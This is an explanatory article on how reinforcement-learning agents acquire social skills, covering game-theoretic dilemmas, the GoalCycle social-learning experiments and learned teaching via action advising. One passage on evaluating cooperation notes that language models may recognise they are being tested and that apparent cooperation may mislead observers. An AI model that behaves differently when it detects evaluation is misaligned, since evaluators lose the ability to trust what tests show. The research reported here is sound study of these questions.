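# How artificial agents learn to help, teach and coordinate with others

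## What social skills are and why reward alone may not produce them

In research on artificial intelligence, social skills are the abilities an agent needs to do well among other agents: helping them, teaching them, learning from them, and coordinating with them. An agent is any system that observes and acts in pursuit of a goal that people have trained or instructed it to pursue. It may be a small neural network steering a coloured square around a grid, or a large language model that writes code and sends messages. When several agents are put together and rewarded for good results, they sometimes learn to cooperate without being built to do so, but often they don't, for reasons that already appear in games with two players and two moves.

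### Helping, teaching, learning from others, coordinating

Helping is acting in a way that brings someone else closer to a goal they are failing to reach. For example, a tall shopper hands a short one a jar from the top shelf. The helper has to recognize the other person's goal and be motivated to help. The short shopper still can't reach the shelf and will need the same help next time.

Teaching aims to change the other party. *The cultural evolution of teaching* (Brandl, Mace and Heyes, 2023) describes two definitions of it. Evolutionary biologists favour a functional one, in which a knowledgeable individual changes its behaviour around a naive one, at some disadvantage to itself or at least with no immediate benefit, and the naive one learns more easily as a result. Many psychologists define teaching by the intention to help another learn. A cook who chops slowly so that her apprentice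 can see the grip meets both definitions if the apprentice learns it. Some ants meet only the functional definition. A well-meant lesson that fails meets only the psychologists' definition. The functional definition is easier to apply to artificial agents, because an experimenter can measure whether the student improved more easily than what the teacher intended.

Social learning is improving one's own behaviour by observing or interacting with others. For example, a traveller in an unfamiliar station might follow the crowd to the exit. The crowd is not teaching her, because nobody in it has changed what they are doing to help her. If she finds the exit alone the next morning, she has retained the behaviour without the people she copied, which researchers call cultural transmission.

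Coordination means choosing actions that fit together. When two people carry a sofa downstairs, one of them walks backwards. It hardly matters which, as long as they don't both try to go first.

Children show many of these skills early. In *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children*, Warneken, Hare and colleagues (2007) had one adult snatch another's pen and put it out of her reach. Of the 18 infants, aged 18 months, who saw her stretch for it, 16 handed it back at least once in ten trials, and offering toys in exchange did not raise the rate. Material rewards may even reduce helping. In *Extrinsic rewards undermine altruistic tendencies in 20-month-olds*, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) found that infants who had received them later helped less than infants who had received praise or nothing. Helping was also common in all the cultures that Zeidler, Schäfer and colleagues (2026)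 studied in *Children from six cultures reliably help their peers—but in different ways*. Among 336 children aged four to nine, the estimated chance of helping a peer who was struggling with a box ranged from 75 to 88 per cent, depending on the culture. Teaching takes longer to develop. In the studies from industrialised societies that Brandl and colleagues review, children of 18 to 24 months point an adult to the right place when she is about to look in the wrong one, three-year-olds demonstrate and give short commands, and five- and six-year-olds explain in words and adjust to what the learner knows. Brandl and colleagues doubt that any of this comes from an instinct for teaching and think children learn to teach by being taught.

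### Learning from reward

An artificial agent that starts from scratch has no such head start. What it usually has is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action, and gets a number, the reward. The rule by which it chooses is its policy, usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible action. Training tries to raise the return, which is the sum of all rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

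return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. When γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

Q-learning, one of the classic methods, shows how the trial and error works. The agent keeps an estimate, Q, of the return it can expect from each action *a* in each situation *s*. After every move it shifts that estimate a little:

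new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

The bracket holds the reward the agent has just received, r, plus the best it now expects from the new situation, s′. The step size α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. After enough repetitions, the agent picks the action with the highest Q. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) note in *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* that, under certain conditions, these estimates provably converge on the right values if the numbers of states and actions are finite. That guarantee applies to a single agent in a fixed environment. The formula has no term for other agents, so their actions affect what the agent learns only through r and s′.

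Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts two or more learners into one environment. *Introduction to Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Herrmann and Abel, 2025) describes its aim as finding the best policies for all of them. Each agent has its own observations, which are often partial (it can't see a partner behind a wall, for example), and what happens next depends on the combination of all the agents' actions. The number of combinations grows quickly as agents are added. If each agent has five possible moves, two agents have 25 joint actions and six have 15,625.

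### Who gets the reward

A designer with several agents has to decide whose results each agent's reward will reflect. The simplest choice is a team reward, where every member gets the same number. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers the case of two drones that serve a network. If both fly to the same busy area, they congest it and leave another uncovered. With made-up scores, and drone A's reward written first in each cell:

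| | B goes north | B goes south |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes north** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **A goes south** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Separate rewards pay each agent for its own result, which need not set them against each other. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together or go after hares alone. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, give it these payoffs:

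| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 |
| **A hunts hare** | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |

Neither hunter gains by deserting a partner who has gone for the stag, and the only risk is going for it alone.

Motives are mixed when the separate rewards partly agree and partly conflict. The best-known case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, again with the payoffs from Dafoe and colleagues:

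| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **A defects** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

A gets 0.5 more by defecting whatever B does, and the same holds for B. If both defect, each gets 0 instead of the 1 they would get by both cooperating. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does.

Real reward arrangements differ by degree, as Du and colleagues illustrate with a football team. Players who care only about winning have a team reward. If whoever scores also gets a bonus, a forward may shoot when passing was the better choice, though the bonus still mostly encourages play that helps the team win. But if the opposing manager offers a much larger sum to the first player to score an own goal, the players' interests conflict with the team's, and knowing the best strategy for winning no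 longer helps much.

### Four obstacles

Take the Stag Hunt first, because it shows the trouble with changing partners in one line of arithmetic. Let p be the probability that B hunts stag. Then hunting stag earns A, on average,

p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−1.2) = 2.2p − 1.2

With a partner who hunts stag nine times in ten, this is 0.78. With one who does so four times in ten, it is −0.32. The rules of the game are the same in both cases, but A's old experience is now misleading. Trial and error relies on an action having a stable expected reward, as *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) explains, and in a thoroughly unstable environment past experience becomes useless. For two agents, the general form is

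P₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) · π₂(a₂ | o₂), summed over B's actions a₂

The left side is the chance, as A experiences it, that action a₁ leads to situation s′. One factor on the right is B's policy π₂, its choice of action given its observation o₂. Each time B learns something, A's environment changes, and A's response then changes B's. This can sometimes help. Du and colleagues report an argument by Leibo and others that a growing population can, under certain conditions, lead agents to abandon their routines and try behaviour they would never have tried otherwise.

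The same arithmetic shows one reason why a social skill may never develop. Two untrained hunters choose at random, so p is 0.5. Hunting stag then earns −0.1 on average and hunting hare earns 0. Both learners drift towards hare, which lowers the expected reward from hunting stag even further. If p started above about 0.55, both would instead learn to hunt stag, which is the best outcome, but they start just below that. So the skill is rewarded only when the partner already has some of it. Communication has a more extreme version of this problem. Dafoe and colleagues point out that without common ground, or shared background knowledge, every signal is meaningless, so a speaker has no reason to signal and a listener has no reason to attend. Teaching is probably the hardest case, because the teacher gives up some reward now to give the lesson, and any benefit depends on the student already being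 able to learn from lessons.

A team reward removes conflicts of interest but creates the problem of credit assignment, which is working out which action, or which agent, caused the reward. Suppose a third drone sits on the ground while A and B cover their two areas perfectly. All three receive the reward of 1, which reinforces the third drone's sitting on the ground. Du and colleagues call this the "lazy agent" problem. One remedy they cover, counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, compares the team's reward with the reward expected if one agent chose afresh from its own policy while the others acted as before. If A flew north, B flew south, and A's policy picks north half the time, the expected reward is 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0 = 0.5, so A's credit is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The idle drone's credit is zero because the team's reward is 1 whatever it does. The calculation needs an estimator, used only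 in training, that takes in every agent's observations and actions. A simulator can supply these, but most real settings have no central overseer that could.

Agents that train together may also form habits that work only with each other. The drone table has two perfect solutions, A north with B south and the reverse, and a pair in training will settle into one of them by chance. They then always receive the full reward, so they get no sign that "A goes north" is a convention rather than a fact about the world. If this A is paired with a B from another training run that also learned to go north, both score 0, although each had a perfect record with its old partner. Researchers therefore distinguish self-play, where an agent trains or plays with copies of itself, from cross-play, where it meets partners from separate training runs. They use the term zero-shot coordination for success with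 an unfamiliar partner at the first meeting. Dafoe and colleagues describe a similar problem with self-driving cars, which did well among other autonomous vehicles but struggled with assertive human drivers, even those who only inched forward at a junction. The usual remedy is to vary the partners during training. It is harder to say how much variety is enough, since nobody can list in advance all the conventions a stranger might have.

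More training does not automatically fix these problems. If the hunters who have settled on hare keep practising, each will keep confirming that hare is the best response to the other's choice.

### The 2020 agenda

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, which Dafoe and colleagues prepared for a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, tried to turn such problems into a field. They objected that machine learning's best-known multi-agent research was on chess, go and poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss and the players have no reason to cooperate. They checked this with a rough count of citations. In machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, around 10 to 15 per cent of multi-agent citations were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent in economics papers. Yet of the 144 distinct games possible between two players with two moves each, the great majority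 involve some common interest.

The agenda sorts what agents need into four capabilities: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. It introduces them through small games in which one capability after another proves insufficient. In one game, two researchers are choosing a topic. One strongly prefers topic C, and the other is happy with either topic as long as they work together. If the second knows what the first prefers, they can both choose C, so *understanding* is enough. Dafoe and colleagues use that word broadly to include behaviour that merely fits what others will do, so a network can have understanding without reasoning about anyone. In the Stag Hunt, knowing the payoffs is not enough, because it is also stable for both players to hunt hare. *Communication* helps because a hunter who announces "stag", and whose partner believes it, then does best by hunting stag.

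Talk is not enough when interests conflict. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players understand the game fully and can promise anything, but each still does better by defecting. A *commitment* would solve this by binding one player to cooperate if and only if the other does. *Institutions*, the last of the four, are the norms and rules that make such commitments possible or change the game itself, for instance by having the same players meet repeatedly, so that defecting now leads to worse results later.

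Teaching comes under communication in this scheme, as "an advanced form of social learning" in which the expert also adapts to the learner. The agenda treats learning to be taught as an important part of learning to teach, and it identifies the main technical difficulty plainly: one can judge a teacher only after the student has learned, so the feedback may arrive long after the teaching began. Methods for dealing with that delay were "nascent" in 2020. The hoped-for gain was large, though. Dafoe and colleagues thought that a program like AlphaZero, which plays chess and go better than any human, would be far more useful if people could learn from its inner workings. (They also discuss downsides, among them agents that cooperate at the expense of outsiders.)

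### Being able and being inclined

All four capabilities concern what agents can do, or what the rules around them make possible. The agenda mostly sets aside whether an agent will use its abilities to benefit others. It takes agents' preferences as given and leaves it to alignment research to make a machine's preferences match what its human intends. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, a call for research proposals, distinguishes capabilities, which are what a system can do, from propensities, which are what it tends to do. Child psychology makes the same distinction. According to *Altruistic helping in human infants and young chimpanzees* (2006), to help someone, an infant must both understand the person's goal and be motivated to help with it.

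The distinction between ability and inclination affects how to interpret an experiment. A team reward settles the agents' inclination as far as reward can, so when the group fails, the likely causes are ability and training. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, agents may fail to cooperate even when they are able to. Success is also ambiguous. Cecilia Elena Tilli, in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, warns that an agent may cooperate only because it is not competent enough at pursuing its own goals, and that observers could be falsely reassured by this. Unconditional cooperation is also undesirable, because an agent that always cooperates loses 0.5 in every round against a partner that always defects. The foundation doubts that anyone would deploy an agent so easy to exploit.

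The two are harder to separate in language-model agents. Tilli attributes the inclinations of current models mainly to fine-tuning, the later stage of training that makes them helpful and harmless, and thinks they are weak evidence about future agents that developers train for other purposes. The models' behaviour also changes with the wording of a scenario. Their training text very likely included the Prisoner's Dilemma, and they may recognise that they are being tested. Tilli proposes measuring one property at a time across many different tasks, and using whole simulated dilemmas mainly to check predictions based on those measurements.

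## Learning by watching an expert in the GoalCycle experiments

A novice can learn from an expert that takes no notice of it, but it first has to discover that the expert's movements carry useful information. Two linked experiments using a game called GoalCycle tested whether reinforcement learning could produce this skill without rewarding the learner for imitation. In the first experiment it could, but only after the designers changed the learner and heavily penalised mistakes. In the second, agents also learned to remember a route after the expert had gone, even when the route was wrong.

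### A hidden order and a fine for guessing

Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, put their agents on a grid of 13 by 13 squares with three goal tiles. The tiles look identical and change places in every episode, which is one play of the game from start to reset. An agent earns 1 for the first tile it reaches and another 1 for each later tile it visits in the right order, round and round until time runs out. A wrong tile costs 1.5. Nothing on the grid shows the order, and three tiles allow two different cycles, so after the first tile an agent on its own has to guess. On average the guess loses:

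0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · (−1.5) = −0.25

Guessing the order of the tiles is worth the risk of a penalty, because an agent that has found the order can collect rewards for the rest of the episode. But a beginner doesn't yet know how to use what a guess reveals, so it learns only that tiles after the first tend to bring penalties.

Two experts share the grid with the novice. Ndousse and colleagues trained the experts by starting with a small penalty and raising it in steps. The experts gain nothing if the novice improves. The novice sees an image of only seven by seven squares, so the experts are often out of view, and the pixels showing other agents aren't labeled. Its one aid is that agents turn from red to blue as they collect rewards and back to red after a penalty, so a blue agent is probably worth following. The idea for this cue comes from research on prestige, the tendency of people and some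 animals to learn from those who seem successful.

### Why ordinary learners ignored the experts

Ordinary reinforcement learning failed here. In every run, agents ended up stopping after one tile, for a total reward of 1, whether they had trained beside experts or alone.

Ndousse and colleagues explain the failure with a simpler example. Suppose the only reward lies behind a locked door, and an expert fetches a key and opens the door while the novice is looking. The novice then wanders about and reaches nothing. In policy-gradient methods, the kind of reinforcement learning they mainly used, an episode changes the policy in proportion to

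Σ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) · Rₜ

Here ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the adjustment to the network that would make action aₜ more likely in situation sₜ, and Rₜ is the reward that followed. If the novice gets no reward all episode, every term is zero, so the policy doesn't change, however instructive the demonstration was. Q-learning soon has the same problem. Without rewards, all its estimates fall to zero, and the target for the open-door situation becomes 0 + γ · 0 = 0, which a network can output without representing the door at all.

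The argument applies exactly to the key and the door, but less exactly to GoalCycle, where the first tile always gives a reward. That reward is the same whatever the experts do, so it doesn't train the novice to represent them either.

### Predicting the next picture

The remedy was to give the network a second task. Besides choosing actions, it had to predict the next picture from the current one and its own action. Training reduced the average error over the T steps of an episode:

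J = (1/T) Σ |sₜ₊₁ − ŝₜ₊₁|

where s is the picture that actually came next and ŝ the predicted one. A loss is any quantity that training tries to make smaller, and researchers call an extra one like this an auxiliary loss. Unlike the policy update, it does not vanish when the reward is zero. An expert crossing the novice's view changes the picture, and the network can predict the change only if it represents the expert and, roughly, where the expert is heading. The policy uses the same internal layers, so it can draw on that information once it turns out to be worth something. The loss does not reward moving as the expert moves.

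With this addition, most runs ended with higher scores than the experts, while the others failed to learn at all. Agents trained with the same loss but without experts still stopped at one tile. A simpler auxiliary loss, which only required the network to reproduce the *current* picture, also helped, but less. So part of the benefit may come from representing the experts in the network, even without predicting what they will do.

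In the GoalCycle experiments, a novice could outperform the expert it learned from by letting the expert go first. The successful novices waited while an expert tried the tiles and took the penalties for mistakes, then joined in once the order was clear. This is social learning, but it isn't cooperative. When Ndousse and colleagues set the penalty to zero, the agents learned to explore for themselves instead of relying on experts.

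### Practice without the expert

Agents that learn to rely on experts can become worse at playing alone. The researchers tested one of the successful agents alone at intervals during its training. Early on, it could solve the game by itself. After about 500,000 episodes, all with experts present, its score with experts was still rising, but its solo score had dropped because it did not explore without an expert to follow.

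Ndousse and colleagues then took a copy of the agent from around that point and continued its training with three-quarters solo episodes and one-quarter with experts. The agent kept its solo skill and still made use of experts when they were present. When alone, it outscored agents that had only trained alone, because those agents never discovered that going round the cycle earns reward. This is good evidence that an agent can keep a skill it learned around experts after they are gone, although the comparison follows a single run.

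### Following strangers in new places

Ndousse and colleagues next tested how agents trained on three tiles performed in new environments without further training. One was a game with four tiles, which has six possible cycles. The other two, Four Rooms and Maze, were larger worlds where walls hid a single goal. Each new environment had its own experts. The social learners easily outscored agents trained alone. They also outscored imitation learners, which were trained to reproduce the experts' actions from records of what the experts saw and did, information the social learners never received.

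In all three worlds, the imitation learners did worse than the three-tile experts they had copied. Those experts were poor models themselves, because with four tiles they entered tiles in the wrong order and got large negative scores. A social learner could stop behaving like its old teachers and follow agents that knew the new world. It still had an advantage in a further maze test that added two agents moving at random.

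The comparison favours the social learners in one respect, because every test included a capable expert and only they had learned to use one. The results therefore measure how well an agent can exploit a new expert more than how well it can find its way alone. That is the right measure for studying social learning, but the agents might compare differently in a maze with no expert.

### GoalCycle in three dimensions

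These agents learned over many thousands of episodes and stored what they learned only in their networks' weights. But a person can watch someone walk a route once and walk it alone a minute later. A team at Google DeepMind set out to train agents to do the same, and reported the work first in a preprint, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2022), and then in a journal version, *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023).

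Their game, GoalCycle3D, replaces the tiles with coloured spheres on bumpy ground, with obstacles to walk round or jump over. The agent senses its surroundings with simulated beams that report what they hit and how far away it is. A wrong sphere costs 1, and the correct cycle now counts in either direction. With n spheres, the chance of hitting on a correct order at random is

2 / (n − 1)!

or one in three for four spheres and one in twelve for five. The expert is a scripted bot that knows the order from the start, whereas the experts on the flat grid had to find it out like everyone else.

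Bhoopchand and colleagues defined a score for cultural transmission (CT) that compares the agent's results in three versions of the same task: with the expert present throughout (A_full), with no expert (A_solo), and with an expert who leaves halfway (A_half). E is the expert's own result.

CT = ½ · (A_full − A_solo) / E + ½ · (A_half − A_solo) / E

Imagine an agent that follows well but forgets. The expert earns 20. The agent earns 18 in its company and 2 alone. When the expert leaves halfway, the agent has earned 9 and picks up only 1 more, for a total of 10. Then

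CT = ½ · (18 − 2)/20 + ½ · (10 − 2)/20 = 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6

If the same agent remembered the route and reached 17 in the halfway version, it would score 0.4 + 0.375 = 0.775. A flawless follower with no memory scores 0.75, so very different agents can get nearly the same score. The preprint acknowledges this weakness, so the team tested memory separately. A score near 0 is also ambiguous, because the agent may have learned nothing or may be so capable that it doesn't need an expert.

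Both kinds of zero score occurred in a single training run, in a small, empty world with four spheres. At first the agent moved about aimlessly and scored near 0. It then learned to follow the bot, which raised the score to 0.75, and later to remember the route, which brought the score close to 1. Finally the score fell back towards 0 while the agent's reward kept climbing, because the agent no longer needed the bot. It tried different orders, noticed which one was rewarded, and then completed the cycle more efficiently than the bot, which always went through the middle of each sphere when touching the edge was enough. Agents trained without an expert never reached this stage, so in this case learning to follow helped the agent learn to solve the task alone.

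### The five ingredients and what happened without them

The agent had an expert bot to watch and a memory, a recurrent network that carries information from one moment to the next. The experiments also used expert dropout, meaning that at each step there was a small chance that the bot would vanish or reappear. An agent that can only follow gets no reward while the bot is gone, so dropout encourages the agent to use its memory.

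An attention loss served the same purpose as next-picture prediction had on the grid. The network had to predict the other player's position relative to its own, and was trained against readings from a sensor that the policy never received. Predicting the present position worked better than predicting past or future ones. The last component was automatic domain randomisation, which gradually made the tasks more varied. The world's size and bumpiness, the number of obstacles, the bot's speed and the rate at which it vanished each had a range. A range widened when the agent's CT score at its edge passed 0.85, and shrank when the score fell below 0.75. The full run took more than 300 hours.

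Bhoopchand and colleagues then trained agents with one ingredient missing, ten runs for each version:

| Missing ingredient | Result |
|---|---|
| Expert | Zero reward; the agent learned to keep away from the spheres |
| Memory | Zero reward |
| Attention loss | Zero reward; the agent acted as if it were alone |
| Expert dropout | Faster progress early on, but the agent could not carry on without the bot |
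| Gradual widening (full variety from the start) | About half the CT score in complex worlds |
| Gradual widening (hardest worlds from the start) | Hardly any learning |

The table is strong evidence that this agent needed each ingredient in this game, but other learners might not. Bhoopchand and colleagues suspect that the attention loss could become unnecessary in a simple enough world or with a stronger learning algorithm. They think dropout is harder to do without, because agents trained without it failed to recall routes even on the flat grid.

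### Recall, a human demonstrator and a "social neuron"

In the memory test, the bot showed the route for 900 steps and then left, and the agent continued alone for nine more 900-step periods. An agent trained without dropout failed as soon as the bot left. The full agent kept scoring well for several periods, although no training episode had lasted longer than two.

The agent also learned from a person. A member of the team who knew the correct order played each test task alone, and the researchers replayed the recorded movements as the expert. On tasks with four spheres in an empty world, the agent's CT score reached 0.85, according to the 2022 preprint, even though it had trained only with bots and in smaller worlds. The score was lower with five spheres. Because the recordings came from one person, they cannot show how the agent would cope with people in general, some of whom would hesitate,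 take detours or try to react to it.

The team tested whether the agent was learning the direction of the cycle from the bot or merely performing better when the bot was present. They borrowed a method that psychologists first used on budgerigars, in which a demonstrator shows one of two equally good solutions and the experimenter records which one the observer picks. Here, the solutions were the two directions round the cycle. In 1,000 trials, every correct cycle the agent completed went in the direction the bot had shown, so the information did come from the bot. It is less clear what the agent stored. It may have remembered a path over the ground or the order of the spheres, and nobody tested this by moving the spheres when the bot left.

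The researchers also trained a small classifier to tell, from the 512 values in the agent's memory, whether the bot was present. The classifier put most of its weight on very few of those values. One of them, which the researchers named the social neuron, changed sharply whenever the bot appeared or vanished. Agents trained without the attention loss had no such neuron. When the researchers scrambled all the values except the social neuron, the classifier could still detect the bot. This shows where the information is but doesn't prove that the agent acts on it, because the scrambling affected only the classifier, not the agent's behaviour. Another neuron became active whenever the agent was inside a sphere, whether or not it was being rewarded.

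### How much of this "emerged"?

Ndousse and colleagues use "emergent" in their title, and Bhoopchand and colleagues describe cultural transmission as emerging from reinforcement learning. This is fair in one sense, because both games rewarded each agent only for its own results and never for copying. Nobody programmed the novices to hang back while an expert took the penalties.

Yet the designers did a lot to encourage learning from experts. On the grid, they chose a penalty that made exploring alone a poor strategy, coloured the successful agents blue and added the prediction task. In GoalCycle3D, they provided bots that already had the solution and gave the network the bots' positions during training. They also used the CT score to choose the next tasks. The preprint states that this was meant to keep the bot better informed than the agent, so that the agent would keep relying on it and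 never reach the independent stage.

The preprint proves that reinforcement learning cannot produce cultural transmission if the learner sees everything that determines its reward, stores a separate value for every situation, and is in a world where the expert's behaviour does not affect that reward. In such a world, watching the expert can help only if something is hidden from the learner or is too complicated for it to represent exactly. In both games, the order in which to visit the goals was hidden.

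What happens when nobody has arranged the world for the purpose? Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025), in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, tried the first GoalCycle recipe in a game modelled on Minecraft, where agents gather wood and stone, make tools, fend off zombies and earn 1 for each of 22 achievements. Jaques had also worked on the original experiment. Agents that could not see the experts managed 15.44 achievements on average. Agents that could see them managed 14.44, or 15.44 with an auxiliary loss for predicting other players. The CT scores were −0.056 without the loss and −0.010 with it, both with a margin of about 0.08. (Here the formula compares agents trained under the three conditions, and not one finished agent in three tests.)

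Ye and colleagues take this to mean that current methods barely learn from experts in such a world. The agents drifted apart, and one can't copy what one can't see. A bonus for staying close did keep them together, but it lowered their other rewards, presumably because a follower explores less and finds fewer resources. All this is plausible, but the test was also a weak one. The experts averaged 15.84 achievements, hardly more than the agents that never saw them. A novice that drew level with the experts in both conditions would have had a CT score of only

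(15.84 − 15.44) / 15.84 ≈ 0.025

which is well inside the margin of error. There was little to learn from these experts, so the result says more about when social learning is worthwhile than about whether the method works. It fits what happened on the grid without a penalty, where agents that could manage alone did so.

The agents did benefit from one another indirectly, by using crafting tables that others had built, something they could do without watching the builder. In a separate run with four beginners and no experts, more than 90 per cent of the tables they used were ones another agent had built, compared with the 75 per cent expected if they had picked among the agents' tables at random.

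### Copying the wrong expert

An agent that has learned to follow experts may also follow a bad one. When a bot in GoalCycle3D demonstrated an incorrect order, the agent followed it and kept repeating the route after the bot had left, even though it lost a point for each wrong sphere and its network received the latest reward as an input. Bhoopchand and colleagues present this as a safety problem. The agent had learned to copy the expert, which had always earned reward in training.

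Random noise in the bot's movement was less of a problem. According to the preprint, the agent could still work out and remember the route with noise in up to 30 per cent of the movement, and could still follow the bot at 50 per cent. But the agent was still misled when the bot took the wrong route without any noise. On the grid, Ndousse and colleagues trained novices beside experts who were good but not excellent. The novices still did better than agents trained alone, but they overtook the experts in only one run in five. As a remedy, Bhoopchand and colleagues propose training with experts of varying quality, including some with goals of their own, so that an agent has to learn whom to copy and when to explore for itself.

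What the learner takes from a demonstration also matters. In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026) compared two simple, hand-built copying rules in a small maze with an expert who left after ten episodes. One rule blended the learner's own preference with a step towards the expert. The other added a bonus to the learner's Q estimate for whatever action it saw the expert take in a given place. They tested each rule on ordinary Q-learners and on Q-learners that also built a map of which move leads where and used it to rehearse moves between real ones.

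Once the expert was gone, the performance of Q-learners that had copied its moves collapsed, falling below that of Q-learners that had never had an expert. They had seen only a small part of the maze and had poor estimates for the rest. Q-learners that had raised their estimates held steady. Learners with a map that had copied the expert's moves replanned once it stopped influencing them, and overtook the rest. When Keßler and colleagues swapped two of the rewards after the expert left, making its example out of date, the raised estimates were misleading for a while, but learners with a map recovered. None of the learners made any guess about what the expert wanted or believed. It seems that a learner with some model of its own can copy rather blindly because it can correct itself later.

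That still leaves the choice of whom to copy. Mirzaei, Shariatpanahi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning*, studied it in the simplest possible setting, a bandit problem, where the learner picks repeatedly from a fixed set of options with unknown average payoffs. The learner sees what others choose but not what they earn, and it doesn't know whether they are experts, beginners or pursuing something else entirely. So it judges them against its own experience. For each option *a* it keeps own(a), the probability, given its results so far, that *a* is the best. It also estimates other(a), how often a given agent has lately chosen *a*. The method, which they derive from a quantity in physics called free energy, amounts to following the agent with the highest value of

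Z = Σ own(a) · other(a)^(1/c), summed over all options

where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 0.5, three options and some invented numbers:

| Candidate | Probability of choosing A, B, C | Z |
|---|---|---|
| The learner itself | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.160 |
| Agent X | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.325 |
| Agent Y | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.136 |
| An agent choosing at random | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.111 |

The learner follows X, who is consistent and mostly picks what the learner already suspects is best. It combines the two sets of probabilities and then chooses A about 98 per cent of the time. If X left, the learner would rely on its own beliefs, since neither Y nor the random agent scores higher.

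The method is weakest at the start. A learner with no experience rates all options equally, so X and Y both get 0.22 and it will follow any agent that seems confident. This matches simulations by Mirzaei and colleagues, in which a learner that could watch both an optimal agent and one that always chose the second-best option tended to follow the second-best agent early on, then stopped as evidence came in. They also proved that the method eventually settles on the best option.

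In simulations with ten options, a learner watching agents that chose at random or always picked the worst option did about as well as it would have alone. It gained from watching other beginners, even ones with a slower learning method, because on some runs the slower method finds the best option first. Two older methods that assume other agents are on average worth copying did badly when only one of several agents was relevant. That assumption does help when the other agents perform well. With a single optimal agent to watch, one of the older methods beat the learner's new method until Mirzaei and colleagues adjusted the new method's settings.

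The GoalCycle3D agent did not check demonstrations against its own results in this way. Adding such a check would be harder than in a bandit problem, where each choice immediately gets its own reward. A GoalCycle agent has to judge a whole route, and it loses reward for every wrong sphere it enters while deciding.

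## Training an agent to teach another

The experts in the GoalCycle games gained nothing when a novice improved, so they had no reason to behave differently around it. An agent has a reason to teach if its reward depends on what the student learns. *Learning to Teach in Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Omidshafiei, Kim and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to two agents that share a task and a team reward. Neither starts as an expert, and each can advise the other by telling it which action to take in its current situation, a method called action advising.

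In earlier methods, agents advised one another using hand-written rules. Most of these rules assumed an expert that always recommended the best action and only had to decide when to give advice. In the new method, LeCTR (Learning to Coordinate and Teach Reinforcement), the agents learn when to ask for advice, when to answer and what to recommend.

### One exchange of advice

Each agent has three policies. Its task policy picks moves, its student policy decides whether to ask for help, and its teacher policy decides how to answer. In one of the test games, agents A and B stand in a corridor of 17 squares, and the team earns 1 if they reach opposite goals. Each sees only its own position. An exchange might go like this:

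1. A is on square 6, and its task policy picks "left".
2. A's student policy takes in the position and A's Q estimates for every action, and asks B for advice.
3. B's teacher policy receives A's position and estimates, along with B's own estimates for that position. It can recommend any of A's actions or decline to answer. It recommends "right".
4. A goes right, receives whatever reward follows, and updates its Q estimates from the result.
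5. A formula scores how much A has learned. A's student policy and B's teacher policy both receive that score as their reward.

B can ask A for advice about B's own move in the same step. Neither agent needs access to the other's network, which would matter if the agents were robots from rival companies.

Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the agents learn the task from scratch with the help of their current advising policies. In the second, the advising policies improve using the scores from step 5. The agents then start the task again as beginners, with the improved advising policies.

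### Advice that pays now and advice that teaches

Using the team's reward as the score for step 5 can be misleading, because an agent can earn a reward by following advice without learning anything. Suppose a delivery robot starts at a crossroads. Going home earns 1, and going to the near depot earns 6. Taking the far road earns nothing in itself but leads to a fork, where the correct turn earns 10. The robot's starting estimates are 1 for going home and 0 for everything else. It uses the Q-learning formula from the first section, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and the teacher has time to guide only one trip.

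On a guided trip to the far depot, the robot makes two updates:

crossroads, far road: 0.5 · 0 + 0.5 · (0 + 0.9 · 0) = 0

fork, correct turn: 0.5 · 0 + 0.5 · 10 = 5

The first update is zero because the robot reached the fork before learning that anything valuable lay beyond it. A guided trip to the near depot needs only one update, 0.5 · 0 + 0.5 · 6 = 3.

| Advice | Earned on the guided trip | New estimate at the crossroads | Earned alone on the next trip |
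|---|---|---|---|
| Far depot | 10 | 0 | 1 (goes home) |
| Near depot | 6 | 3 | 6 |

A teacher rewarded with the team's score recommends the far depot. If the teacher is instead rewarded for the improvement in what the robot earns alone, it gets 0 for recommending the far depot and 5 for the near one. With time for two guided trips, the far depot becomes the better recommendation again. A second trip down the far road would raise the estimate at the crossroads to 0.5 · 0.9 · 5 = 2.25, which beats going home, and from then on the robot would earn 10 by itself. So a teacher's reward has to measure later learning, and measuring it too early can miss the benefit of a good lesson.

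Omidshafiei and colleagues showed the first of these problems in their simplest game, where two agents each choose between two actions for five rounds. When the teachers were given the team's reward, the score during lessons rose as the teachers improved, but agents that had learned under those teachers played badly without them. The teachers had learned to recommend the best action every time, so they never advised the students to explore.

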